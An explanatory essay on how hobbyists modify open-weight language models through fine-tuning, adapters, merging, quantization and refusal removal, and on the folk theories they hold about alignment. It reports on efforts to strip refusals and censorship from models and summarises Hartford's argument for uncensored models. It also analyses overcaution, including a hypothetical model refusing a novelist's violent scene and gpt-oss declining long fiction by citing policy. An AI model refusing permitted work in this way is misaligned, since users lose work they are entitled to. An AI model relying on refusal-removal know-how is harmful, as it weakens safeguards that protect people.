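# What hobbyist fine-tuners believe about AI alignment

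## How hobbyists change a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Its output for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. Companies including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of some of their models. Anyone with enough computer memory can download such an open-weight model, run it and alter it. Many who do so are hobbyists, with no research or product job in the field. They retrain models on stories, code or a favourite character's lines, blend several models into one, remove refusals (cases where a model declines to do what a user asks), and post the results for others to download.

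The changes hobbyists make to a language model can affect its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits an intended set of goals or values. Hobbyists therefore make alignment decisions whether or not they use the word, and they rely on informal theories about where a model's values are located and how training affects them. Judging those theories requires some knowledge of what hobbyists are changing.

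### From next-word prediction to a chat product

A developer begins with a large body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares that output with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.8 gives about 0.22. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the average loss, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. This process, repeated over trillions of tokens, is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

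Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes a base model as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, rather than a table of stored completions. A base model can continue almost any kind of document, but it makes an awkward assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Post-training turns the base model into a model people can talk to. In instruction tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers. In preference training, human or AI raters compare several answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Post-training produces much of a chatbot's persona, the character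 it presents in its answers, and most of its refusals. Lin stresses that both steps update the same weights that pretraining set.

### Weights, prompt, memory and filter

Companies usually offer a model to the public as part of a product, which also shapes the model's behaviour. The product places a system prompt before the conversation, with instructions such as what name and tone to use and which subjects to avoid. The model processes these instructions and the user's message together as one text. An edit to the system prompt takes effect at the next reply without changing the model's weights.

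Lin distinguishes three things that "memory" can mean. The weights hold a lossy, compressed trace of the training data. The context, which is the text the model is currently processing, holds the current conversation until it gets too long to fit. A product may also keep notes, profiles or documents in an outside store and paste some of them into the context. When a chatbot greets a returning user by name, the name has usually come from such a store. The weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so correcting a model that runs on someone's desktop doesn't teach it anything lasting.

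Filters are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's answer and can block either one. Users can easily mistake a filter for the model, as with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. Its makers pretrained it and then post-trained it under state-mandated constraints. Lin reports that filters on the company's servers also check conversations in the official app, and cut off or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A hobbyist who downloads R1 gets only the weights, without the filters, the app's system prompt or any stored memory, but the weights retain part of the censorship.

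Independent groups have also changed how R1 responds to suppressed political questions. Some retrained it on factual answers to those questions, while others edited or compressed its weights directly. According to Lin, both approaches produced models that refused less on political subjects and kept most of their reasoning or benchmark performance.

The example also shows why a casual comparison can mislead. If a downloaded model seems franker than the app, the user cannot tell whether the prompt, the filters or the setting made the difference, because all three changed. Lin's remedy is to hold the outside filters constant and compare versions of the weights.

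### Persona files and full fine-tuning

The easiest change requires no training. A persona file, which role-players call a character card, is a text file that describes a character, and the chat software inserts it into the context much as it would a system prompt. The cards that *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) used to test role-playing models are typical, with fields for identity, personality, speaking style, likes and dislikes, background, the current scene, example dialogue and guidelines for interaction. A good card can turn a polite assistant into a sullen sea captain within one message, and the character disappears when the user swaps the card for another.

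The other methods hobbyists use all change the model's weights. Records on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, show which model another was derived from and distinguish four ways of deriving it. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) lists these as fine-tuning, merging, adapters and quantization.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. As in post-training, the computer runs the model on the examples, measures the loss and adjusts the weights. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, is the most flexible method and the hardest to do at home. Besides the weights, the computer must hold a gradient (the direction and size of the suggested change) for each one, and usually two running averages as well, so training takes several times as much memory as running the same model.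 The process itself can also be difficult. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) examined discussions on Hugging Face and found that about a fifth of the threads on fine-tuning came from people who needed help with the process, and that the talk centred on smaller models.

### Adapters

Most hobbyists who train at all train an adapter, also called a LoRA (for "low-rank adaptation"). The idea is to freeze the original weights and learn a small correction to them. A language model stores most of its weights in large rectangular grids, or matrices, and for each matrix that the hobbyist chooses to adapt, the correction takes this form:

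W' = W + BA

Here W is the original matrix, which stays fixed, and W' is the matrix that the altered model uses. Training changes only B and A, which are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of about seven billion weights, it has 16,777,216 entries. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so together they hold 131,072, about 0.8% as many as W.

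Multiplying B by A produces a full 4,096 by 4,096 grid, so the correction can alter every entry of W, but not independently. A reduces the 4,096 numbers coming into the layer to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so everything the adapter adds must pass through a channel 16 numbers wide. The method relies on the assumption that a channel this narrow is enough for a new style or skill. The hobbyist chooses the rank, and a higher rank widens the channel but uses more memory. One of the two thin matrices normally starts at zero, as in the adapters of *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), so BA is also zero and the altered model begins as an exact copy of the original.

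The finished adapter is a small file that other people can download and attach to their own copy of the model. They can also add BA into W and save the sum, so that the adapter is no longer a separate part. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* did this with its own adapters and found that the combined models behaved like the ones they came from.

An adapter fits only one particular W, and people overlook this. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked three public adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from a French company, before combining them. The adapter for code failed the check because it was trained on version 0.1 of the model and the other two were trained on version 0.3. The file would have had the right shape for either version, so only the declared version revealed the mismatch.

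### Merging

A merge combines the weights of two or more existing models without further training. The simplest method averages each weight across the models. A more general method, called task arithmetic, represents what each model learned in fine-tuning as a task vector. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) defines a task vector as the fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the base model it started from. The hobbyist adds up the task vectors of several models, multiplies the sum by a chosen number, and adds the result to the base model's weights.

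Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in a model fine-tuned on code and 0.48 in a model fine-tuned on Japanese. The differences from the base are +0.03 and −0.02. With a multiplier of one half, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.5 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.505, which is the average of the two fine-tuned weights. The software does this for every weight, and if the merge works, the resulting model can write code for a user who asks in Japanese.

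Crisostomi attributes the success of merging to the models' shared origin. Two networks trained from different random starts can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated parts. Models fine-tuned from one base mostly keep that base's order, but their tasks can still interfere. *Audit Before You Merge* combined the two Mistral adapters that had passed its check. Task arithmetic with a multiplier of one half stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the unmerged baseline on a test of school mathematics, while a naive merge lost measurably more.

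Merging appeals to hobbyists because it needs no training data and little skill, and sometimes not even a graphics card. Crisostomi reports that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, but doesn't date the count. Predicting how a merge will affect the character of the models that go into it is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

### Quantization

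Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, which allows 65,536 values. At 4 bits there are only 16, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. A model of 35 billion weights shrinks from about 70 gigabytes to a little under 20. In *My local model setup on an M4 Pro Mac mini*, Lewis (2026) describes running a 4-bit model of that size on a desktop computer with 48 gigabytes of memory.

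Hobbyists usually run a quantized copy of a model, which is smaller than the original but also slightly different. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, measured how far various alterations move a small model's weights, using an angle that is zero for equivalent models and close to 1.57 for unrelated ones. Rounding to 8 bits moved the weights by 0.020, to 4 bits by 0.258 and to 3 bits by 0.528. A hundred steps of fine-tuning moved them by 0.018. The size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to the size of the change in behaviour, because fine-tuning pushes the weights towards a goal, while rounding errors move them in scattered directions.

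### Editing out refusals

Some hobbyists edit a model's weights solely to make it stop refusing requests. The resulting models go by names such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", and some are popular. In late 2026, four of the thirty entries on one page of trending models in Hugging Face's *Models* listing had one of those words in their names. One of the four was an image generator. Another, built on Alibaba's Qwen, was listed with 1.73 million downloads.

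### Who does this, and where

The best-studied hobbyist forum is r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run models on their own machines. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written there between March 2023 and January 2025, and counted 61,408 different commenters. They describe a mix of casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry. In the threads they read closely, members said they used open models for reliability, privacy, the pleasure of experimenting, and escape from what they saw as prescriptive censorship. Many of these people only run models and never alter one, so the number of commenters can't be used to estimate the number of fine-tuners.

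Hobbyists give different reasons for avoiding commercial services. Lewis calls these services "rented land" because the owner can raise the price or swap the model without notice. Hegghammer, an academic who works with jihadi propaganda, wanted to process it safely at home and spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards. Two years later, in *Are local LLMs worth it?* (2026), he judged the effort a bit of a failure because the models in data centres had stayed well ahead of anything he could run.

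Role-players are another large group, but researchers have mostly counted them on hosted sites. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) covered 2.1 million characters made by users, many drawn from existing fiction. These users write the characters but don't change the model's weights. It is unknown how many role-players run altered models at home.

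Most of the altered models end up on Hugging Face. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn report, puts the site's total at more than three million public models, over 170,000 of them derived from Qwen. The total includes models for images, speech and robots, and it is a poor guide to how many people are involved. According to the same account, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the site's new repositories in September 2026.

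Most of the models are also barely used. According to the company's summer report, as cited in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), the total number of models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day, but 85.6% of all models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Much of their work is quantizing, adapting and redistributing companies' models, which to a fair extent determines what ordinary users can run. Those users often know little about the models they download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models and found that the descriptions published with later generations are shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated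 text. Ritch compared weights directly and found several models whose stated parent was probably wrong.

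## What folk theories are and what is known about hobbyists' beliefs

A hobbyist who downloads a model with a thin or inaccurate description has to guess how other people have already changed its weights and what further training will do. People make such guesses using folk theories, which are informal explanations of how something works that they use to decide what to do. Lin notes that these theories are often partial and tacit. Someone can act on one for years without putting it into words, which makes folk theories hard to study with a questionnaire.

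### How a folk theory differs from a value, a slogan and a hypothesis

Lin uses "folk" to describe the explanation, and the word implies nothing about the skill of the person giving it. Researchers, policymakers and hobbyists hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge. A programmer may know exactly how an adapter changes a matrix but have only a hunch about why the adapted model became ruder.

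A value is a view about what matters, such as the wish for privacy, and evidence can't refute it. Lee and colleagues quote a member of r/LocalLLaMA who uses language models in therapy and runs them locally to protect patients' privacy. The belief that a local model sends nothing off the machine is a theory about how the software works, so evidence can settle it. It would be false, for example, if the chat program had web search switched on. People arguing about AI often defend a value and a theory in the same sentence.

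Slogans are harder to separate from folk theories, because a slogan can become one. Lin gives the history of several. "Stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a long critique of large models' scale, the origins of their data and the harm that synthetic text can do. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy about compression. "Bullshit generators" was a reference to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of "bullshit", which is indifference to truth. Each phrase became a folk theory when people dropped the original argument and used the phrase to explain language models in general. Someone who jokingly calls a chatbot "just autocomplete" holds a folk theory only if they also draw conclusions from the phrase, such as that a chatbot can never solve an unfamiliar problem.

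A scientific hypothesis is specific enough for a test to count against it. "Rounding the weights to four bits barely reduces quality" is a folk theory because it doesn't specify which models it covers, how to measure quality or how large a reduction would be too much. To turn it into a hypothesis, someone has to name a model, a test and a drop in score that would prove the claim wrong. Hobbyists sometimes do this. Lee and colleagues describe a member who compared several methods of quantization, and others then added their own results for 8-bit, 6-bit, 5-bit and 4-bit versions. Another thread in their sample reported that quantization seemed more harmful to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta.

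### Why people ignored security advice

The best-known study of folk theories about computers is *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010), which set out to learn why many home users in the 2000s ignored the advice that security companies and experts gave them. Wash interviewed 33 home computer users in the American Midwest, excluding people with training in computing, about the threats they thought they faced. He found eight folk theories, four about viruses and four about hackers.

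Some of the people he interviewed knew only that viruses were bad. They had little idea where viruses came from or what they did, so they had little reason to prefer one precaution to another. Others thought viruses were buggy software that made computers crash. On that view, a virus arrives only when someone installs it, so a person who is careful about downloads has little need for a virus scanner. People who thought viruses were mischief, written to annoy strangers, expected to lose files and had a good reason to keep backups. Those who thought criminals used viruses to collect bank details had a reason to scan their computers regularly but less reason to keep backups, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

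Beliefs about hackers had similar effects. Some people pictured hackers as digital graffiti artists, clever young vandals who might attack anyone. Others pictured burglars looking for credit card numbers, which gave ordinary households a reason to take precautions. But some believed that hackers target only "big fish", the rich and important, and others that hackers are contractors who steal large databases for organised criminals. Either of these last two beliefs gave owners of ordinary computers a reason to take no precautions, because they didn't expect to be targets.

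Wash then used these theories to explain why botnets were so difficult to eliminate. A botnet is a large group of home computers that an attacker has taken over and uses to attack somebody else. The attacker wants each computer for its internet connection, so the owner doesn't have to be rich or keep anything valuable on it, and may notice nothing wrong. None of the eight theories would lead a person to expect such an attack, so someone could follow every precaution that made sense under their own theory and still leave their computer open to it.

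The people Wash interviewed often had a reason for ignoring advice. Somebody who believes that hackers only rob banks thinks the advice is about a threat they don't face, so repeating it would do little. The same may well be true of a hobbyist who disregards a warning on a model's download page. Before calling that person careless, a researcher would do well to ask what they think the weights contain and what they think training does, since the warning may be irrelevant if they are right.

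The study has limits. Wash found his interviewees partly through people he already knew, so his interviews show what kinds of theory exist but not how common each one is. He relied on what they told him about their habits. He also screened out people with training in computing, who are the most likely to fine-tune a model.

Wash and Emilee Rader later argued, in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* (2011), that a technically wrong theory can still lead to good security decisions, so replacing it with a correct one may not always be necessary. For example, the belief that hackers are like burglars describes most attacks badly, but it gets people to protect their computers. For *Too Much Knowledge?* (2015), they surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users. Many held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to report taking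 precautions. This is a correlation between self-reports, so it can't show that firmer beliefs would have changed anyone's behaviour. Still, it is a reason to be careful about talking people out of a theory without giving them another.

### Three questions to ask of a folk theory

A folk theory's accuracy is therefore separate from its harmfulness, and a fair assessment has to cover both. The main questions are what is true in the theory, what is confused in it, and what it leads people to do. These match three columns in a table that Lin, a psychologist, made to sort out common beliefs about language models.

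Lin argues that six common beliefs each start from something true but go wrong by ignoring one of four distinctions. The first is between a model's training objective and the behaviour of the finished product. The second is between the range of outputs a model could produce and the particular outputs a user sees. The third is between information held in the weights, in the context and in an outside store. The fourth is between skill at a task and agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions.

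| Belief | What is true in it | What it confuses | What it leads people to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's just autocomplete" | Developers train base models to predict the next token | The training objective and the finished product | Dismiss what a model can do with tools |
| "It's the average of the internet" | Pretraining fits the common patterns in a huge body of text | All the answers a model could give and the ones a product usually gives | Treat bland answers as inevitable |
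| "It only memorises its training data" | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Compressed traces in the weights and a library of documents | Treat every answer as copied, and overlook real leaks |
| "It remembers everything about me", or "it remembers nothing" | The weights stay fixed in use, but a product may keep notes | Weights, context and outside stores | Expect it to learn from chats, or assume it keeps no data |
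| "Fine-tuning is a removable filter" | Some products do have separate filters | Training and filtering | Assume that undoing it is free |
| "It thinks like a person", or "it understands nothing" | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill and agency | Credit it with beliefs, or write off its skills |

The autocomplete belief, for example, accurately describes pretraining, but people are wrong to treat it as a limit on what the product can do. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that let a language model query public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Every step of GeneGPT's work was still next-token prediction, but some of the predicted tokens were database queries, and the results went into the context for the next prediction.

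Lin also gives each belief a testable question. For "the average of the internet", the question is what happens when the user changes the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. If the answers stop being bland, the blandness was a product choice. Hobbyists are well placed to run this test because they control both settings.

Hobbyists can also misread a model's behavior if they don't distinguish changes to its weights from randomness in its output. One member of r/LocalLLaMA complained that unannounced updates to a commercial service had broken their workflow, and another that a service gave wildly different answers to an identical prompt. The company may well have caused the first problem. The varying answers are weaker evidence of a secret change, because the software usually draws at random from the model's probabilities, so answers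 to the same prompt can differ even when the weights haven't changed.

Lin's taxonomy is an argument about how the beliefs go wrong, and he did not measure how many people hold them. He drew them from scientific writing, public debate and institutional guidance, then applied the taxonomy to academic publishers' AI policies. He found five of the six beliefs there in some form. The belief about fine-tuning was missing, which is unsurprising because journal editors, unlike people who retrain models at home, don't need a theory about fine-tuning.

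Some of Lin's verdicts are also less secure than others. Anyone with the weights can check that they stay fixed during a conversation. But philosophers still dispute the questions behind his claims that current models have no unified beliefs and no consciousness, so a hobbyist who disagrees with him there isn't necessarily confused. The three questions are more useful if the answer to the second can be "nothing", because some folk theories are right, and others are right about one kind of model or one way of training it.

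### A folk theory of what weights are

Lee and colleagues recorded a disagreement on r/LocalLLaMA about what makes a model "open source", a term for software whose human-readable code anyone may use, change and share. One camp wanted everything needed to rebuild the model, including the training code and data. Another camp argued that licences for ordinary software had never required this of a program's icons and other fixed resources, which users could always supply themselves. This camp's folk theory was that weights are also ready-made files supplied by the user, so a model counts as open source if the code that runs it is open.

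The comparison is partly right, because the program that runs a model is separate from the weights and can run many different models. But unlike new icons, which don't affect how a program behaves, new weights change nearly everything about a model's answers, including what it refuses. The members also thought of weights as precompiled, like a program that a developer has translated from readable code into machine instructions. Altering such a program usually means going back to the readable code, but hobbyists alter weights every day without seeing the original training data.

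The theory matters because it affects what people ask a company for. Someone who thinks of weights as a resource file has little reason to want the training data. The data and the training code are the best evidence of what a company trained its model to do, and without them outsiders have to work that out from the model's behaviour. Other members agreed that the training material was missing but also saw little reason to want it. They called it "economically useless" because almost nobody could afford to repeat the training. That is a sound argument about rebuilding a model, but people can also learn from reading the training data.

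### What the study of r/LocalLLaMA can show

That dispute is one of the few published examples of hobbyists reasoning about weights in their own words. Lee and colleagues studied how members understood openness, what drew them to open models or put them off, and how they solved problems together. Their questions did not cover what members think training does to a model's values.

The researchers had 52,518 posts, far too many to read, so they used software to group them by similarity. It produced 56 topics, and the researchers chose the 23 relevant to their questions. They also drew on the many posts that fitted no topic. They then looked at the posts with the most comments and read a selection closely. The paper gives the size of this selection as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place, and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. The count of 134 posts is the better one to use because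 it matches the paper's breakdown of 55 posts on openness and adoption and 79 on development. The larger number of comments may be the total in the threads, including comments the researchers didn't code.

Choosing the busiest threads favours subjects that people like to argue about, so a belief that everyone on the forum shares could be almost absent from the sample. One researcher did all the coding, though the team met regularly to question their decisions. The data stop in January 2025, nearly two years ago, and the forum's members have had many new models to form opinions about since then.

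Individual members are also hard to track. At least half of the 5,647 people in the sample wrote only one comment in it. A single comment can show that somebody expressed an idea, but not whether they act on it or how it fits with their other beliefs. A researcher reading old forum threads also can't ask follow-up questions, as Wash could when an answer was vague.

The people who post are also a self-selected group. Hobbyists who fine-tune models alone, or who discuss it only on private chat servers, don't appear on Reddit. Members were evidently unsure how many posters had ever trained a model, since two threads in the sample were titled "Do you guys finetune models?" and "How many people are fine tuning?"

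Even so, the study contains good evidence of how the forum treats factual claims. When someone posted impressive benchmark results, experienced members pointed out tests that looked hand-picked, or reported that the model had failed on their own tasks. When one member released a model called WizardVicunaLM with a new training method, others asked to see the method tried on models of other sizes. Several then donated computing power and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. People who test claims this way can find out that they are wrong, at least about things they can measure.

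### What surveys of the public can show

Researchers know more about the beliefs of people who only use chatbots than about those of hobbyist fine-tuners. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with laypeople and sorted their folk theories into three areas: how a chatbot works and where its knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like, and what users expect of it. Participants built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. The theories shaped how participants used chatbots.

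Hobbyists have the same materials to work with, and some of their vocabulary is more suggestive than "machine learning". "Uncensored", for instance, implies that somebody has removed a censor and left the author's words as they were, which is a small theory of what happened to the weights. A focus group of laypeople can't show whether hobbyists understand the word that way. Focus groups are good for studying how people reason aloud, but they are a poor way to count beliefs because they have few participants, who hear one another's answers.

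In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about how chatbots work. Mishra (2026) analysed the published data in *How do people think AI works?*. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% chose the correct answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions.

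People did worse on the question of how a chatbot produces its answers. Only 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next, while 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% chose a script of prewritten replies, and 6% thought that a person in the background wrote each answer. The respondents weren't guessing at random, since nearly half chose the database, but the correct answer was only slightly more common than the 25% expected from random guessing.

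The database answer has some basis, because many chatbots search the web or a set of documents before they reply, and a person who has watched one list its sources has seen it look something up. The mistake is to think that the reply itself is stored ready-made in the database. A person can also choose the survey's correct answer and still hold one of Lin's six misconceptions, because the autocomplete belief in his table also starts from "guessing the next word."

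Regular users did no better than anyone else. Mishra found that 27% of them correctly identified what a chatbot does with a prompt, while 44% chose the database. People apparently learn little about how a chatbot works by using it, perhaps because the chat window looks much the same whichever theory is true.

Researchers at Rutgers University found a similar pattern a year later, and also asked people how much they thought they knew. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports their July 2026 survey, in which 5,154 American adults judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. On average people got 48% right, although 59% had said they understood the basics of how AI works. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 49%.

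Random guessing would average 50% on a test of this kind. That makes the result look very poor, but how poor depends on details that Rutgers left out of its announcement, such as the wording of the statements and whether people could answer "don't know". The researchers used a non-random online panel, weighted to match the population. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that "use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge." The figures fit her reading, but they compare different people at one time, and confident people may be quicker to take up AI.

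These percentages are a poor guide to what hobbyists believe. Someone who has trained an adapter has prepared the examples, watched the loss fall and seen the model's answers change, and is unlikely to think that programmers wrote its rules by hand. The finding about confidence is more relevant, because fine-tuning is a form of practice with a tool, and such practice can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Hobbyists get more feedback from fine-tuning than from chatting, but they mostly learn whether the model now does what they wanted, and much less about what else has changed.

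None of these studies asked fine-tuners what they believe about alignment. Download counts can't fill that gap, because people may download the same model with different beliefs. One person may download an uncensored model believing that removing refusals leaves everything else intact, while another may expect damage and accept it. A study modelled on Wash's could distinguish them by asking fine-tuners what they expect a particular round of training to change and what they do as a result. For now, claims about hobbyists' theories have to rely on what they write in forums and model descriptions, which can show that some hobbyists hold a belief and how they defend it, but not how many share it.

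### When hobbyists were ahead of the researchers

In 2023, hobbyists' informal reasoning about how models work matched and then briefly surpassed published research on one problem, the limit on how much text a model could handle. Meta's first LLaMA models, released that February, could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 English words. Their output became incoherent past that limit, which was a nuisance for anyone using them to write a long story.

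The limit came from how the model keeps track of word order. When LLaMA compares two tokens, it first takes the numbers that represent each token, groups them in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a token at position m, the angle for pair number i is

m × 10,000^(−2i/d)

where d is 128 in these models and i runs from 0 to 63. The pairs behave like the hands of a clock. The fastest turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by only about 0.0001 radians. By the end of a 2,048-token text the slowest hands have covered a small part of the dial. In a longer text they move on to angles that the model never met in training.

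A hobbyist known as kaiokendev tried compressing the positions instead of extending them. If the software divides every position by four, token 8,000 gets the angles for position 2,000, which was covered in training. This produces fractional positions such as 1,999.75, but a model can handle those after a little fine-tuning. Researchers at Meta independently arrived at the same method. Their June 2023 paper, *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, acknowledges the hobbyist's blog post as concurrent work.

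Within days, a member of r/LocalLLaMA with the username bloc97 had posted an improvement. Dividing every position by four also slows the fast hands, and the model needs those to tell neighbouring words apart. Borrowing loosely from theoretical work on how neural networks learn rapidly changing signals, bloc97 proposed leaving the positions alone and replacing the number 10,000 with a larger one. To stretch the context by a factor s, the new number is

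10,000 × s^(d/(d−2))

For a factor of four this comes to about 40,900. The fastest hand then turns as before, the slowest turns at a quarter of its old speed, and the others fall in between. According to the post, LLaMA models could now handle more than 8,000 tokens with no fine-tuning and only a small loss of quality. The poster and three co-authors then published a refined version that year as *YaRN*, which DeepSeek later used to lengthen the context of its V3 model.

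The reasoning behind the Reddit post was a folk theory, an informal picture of what the fast and slow hands were for, and it led to a better method than the one in Meta's paper. It was also easier to test than most beliefs about alignment, because anyone with a graphics card could change one number, run the model on a long document and see within minutes whether the average loss went up. Hobbyists have no single number to check when they think that a merge has kept a model's honesty, or that an edit removed its refusals and nothing else.

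## What hobbyists mean by alignment

Hobbyists use "alignment" to mean several different things, which is one reason they have no single number to check. In a forum argument, an aligned model may be one that does what its user intends, refuses harmful requests, holds good values, or serves the company that made it. People who agree about everything a model does can therefore disagree about whether it is aligned.

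### Four meanings of the word

Doing what the user intends is close to a narrow definition some researchers use, in which a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition is about the system's aims rather than its skill, so a model that tries to translate a letter and makes mistakes can still be aligned. It also requires more than literal obedience, since someone who asks for a shorter essay doesn't want the last page cut off.

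Other people use "alignment" to mean refusing harmful requests. Eric Hartford, in *Uncensored Models* (2023), describes alignment as what stops a model from teaching people to make bombs or methamphetamine. Textbooks use the word more broadly. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts both instruction tuning and preference training as alignment. By that standard, a chat model that refuses nothing is still partly aligned, because somebody trained it to answer questions.

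Whether a model holds good values is harder to check, because it depends on why the model gives an answer and what it would do in situations nobody has tried. A model may refuse to help with a poisoning because it recognises a familiar kind of question, then help when the user rewords it. People also disagree about which values are good. Gabriel (2025) argues in *A Matter of Principle* that neither the popular formula "helpful, honest and harmless" nor following human intentions gives complete guidance to a system that has to deal with many parties.

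When hobbyists say that a model serves its developer, they usually mean it as an accusation. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describe alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, such as the developer at the user's, the user at society's, or society at the user's.

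Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies owe regular users of their assistants the kind of loyalty a trustee owes a beneficiary. The company controls how the assistant behaves, and users can't check whether the company is acting in their interests. He leaves open whether anyone owes that duty when people run or fine-tune an open-weight model themselves.

### A novelist's violent scene

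Suppose a novelist runs an open-weight model at home and asks it for a scene in which a torturer questions a prisoner. She wants the scene to frighten readers and doesn't need usable detail about injuring anyone. The model declines and suggests ending the chapter before the violence starts.

If the model understood what she wanted but prioritized something else, it is misaligned with her. If it thought she was planning a crime, it could still be described, under the narrow definition, as trying to help but misreading the situation. The model doesn't write the scene in either case, so she can't easily tell which happened.

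The model is right to refuse this request if the developer wants no graphic violence at all, but the refusal is a false alarm if the rule is meant to keep people from getting hurt, because it protects nobody.

The refusal is poor evidence of good values, since plenty of decent people write and edit torture scenes. It probably serves the developer by avoiding a news story about its gory chatbot. But the developer also loses if the novelist gives up and downloads a competitor's model.

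Under Gabriel and Keeling's scheme, the case could count as society or the developer gaining at the user's expense, but only if the restriction is disproportionate. They want assistants to be loyal to their users, within limits. The novelist and the developer could agree on every fact about the refusal and still disagree about whether it was proportionate.

If a man asks the same model for threatening messages to send to his former wife and it writes them, the verdicts reverse. The model has done what its user intended but failed to refuse a harmful request.

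### What counts as censorship

Hobbyists use "censorship" just as loosely. It can refer to a refusal that the developer trained into the weights, a filter on a company's server, or an answer that leaves something out. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates hard censorship, such as an outright refusal, from soft censorship, such as playing down an important fact. Omissions are harder to notice than refusals because the user has to know what is missing. A hobbyist who has removed a model's refusals may therefore call it uncensored even though its answers still leave out the same facts.

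"Alignment" can even cover a limit on length. In a Hugging Face thread titled *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens*, a user complained that an open-weight model from OpenAI refused to write a long piece of fiction in one go, citing company policies. The user called such limits "wholly inappropriate" for a model on someone's own machine and predicted they would push people to remove all its refusals.

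A limit that saves computing power on OpenAI's servers doesn't help someone running the model on their own, so the complaint is reasonable if OpenAI did train the limit in. The model's own statement is weak evidence that it did. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the commentator thezvi reported that many people were also complaining about the model's safety mechanisms, which seemed obtrusive. OpenAI calls safety "foundational to our approach to open models" in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), but safety is a poor justification for refusing a novel because of its length.

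"Censorship" also carries a moral judgement. Hobbyists use the same word for a government's suppression of information about the Tiananmen protests and for a company's reluctance to let its model write gore, although many people would condemn the first and accept the second.

### Hartford's case for uncensored models

Hartford, who makes models called Dolphin and Samantha, wrote his essay because many people had asked how he made his uncensored ones. Most of it is instructions, but he first argues that such models should exist. He gives four reasons, which work as premises:

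1. There is no one true alignment. Popular models reflect American popular culture, American law and progressive politics, because their makers trained them on ChatGPT's answers. Every demographic and interest group deserves its own model.
2. Alignment gets in the way of legitimate uses. Novels contain murderers, adults enjoy erotic role-play, and someone can wonder how a bomb works without wanting to build one.
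3. A computer should do what its owner wants, as a toaster or a car does. A model running on that computer shouldn't decide for itself whether to answer.
4. Alignment should be "composable", meaning that people can add the version they want. To do that, they must start from a model that follows instructions but is otherwise unaligned.

Hartford thinks OpenAI's alignment is "pretty good" for general purposes, and that popular public services should resist dangerous questions. He concludes only that uncensored models should be available as well.

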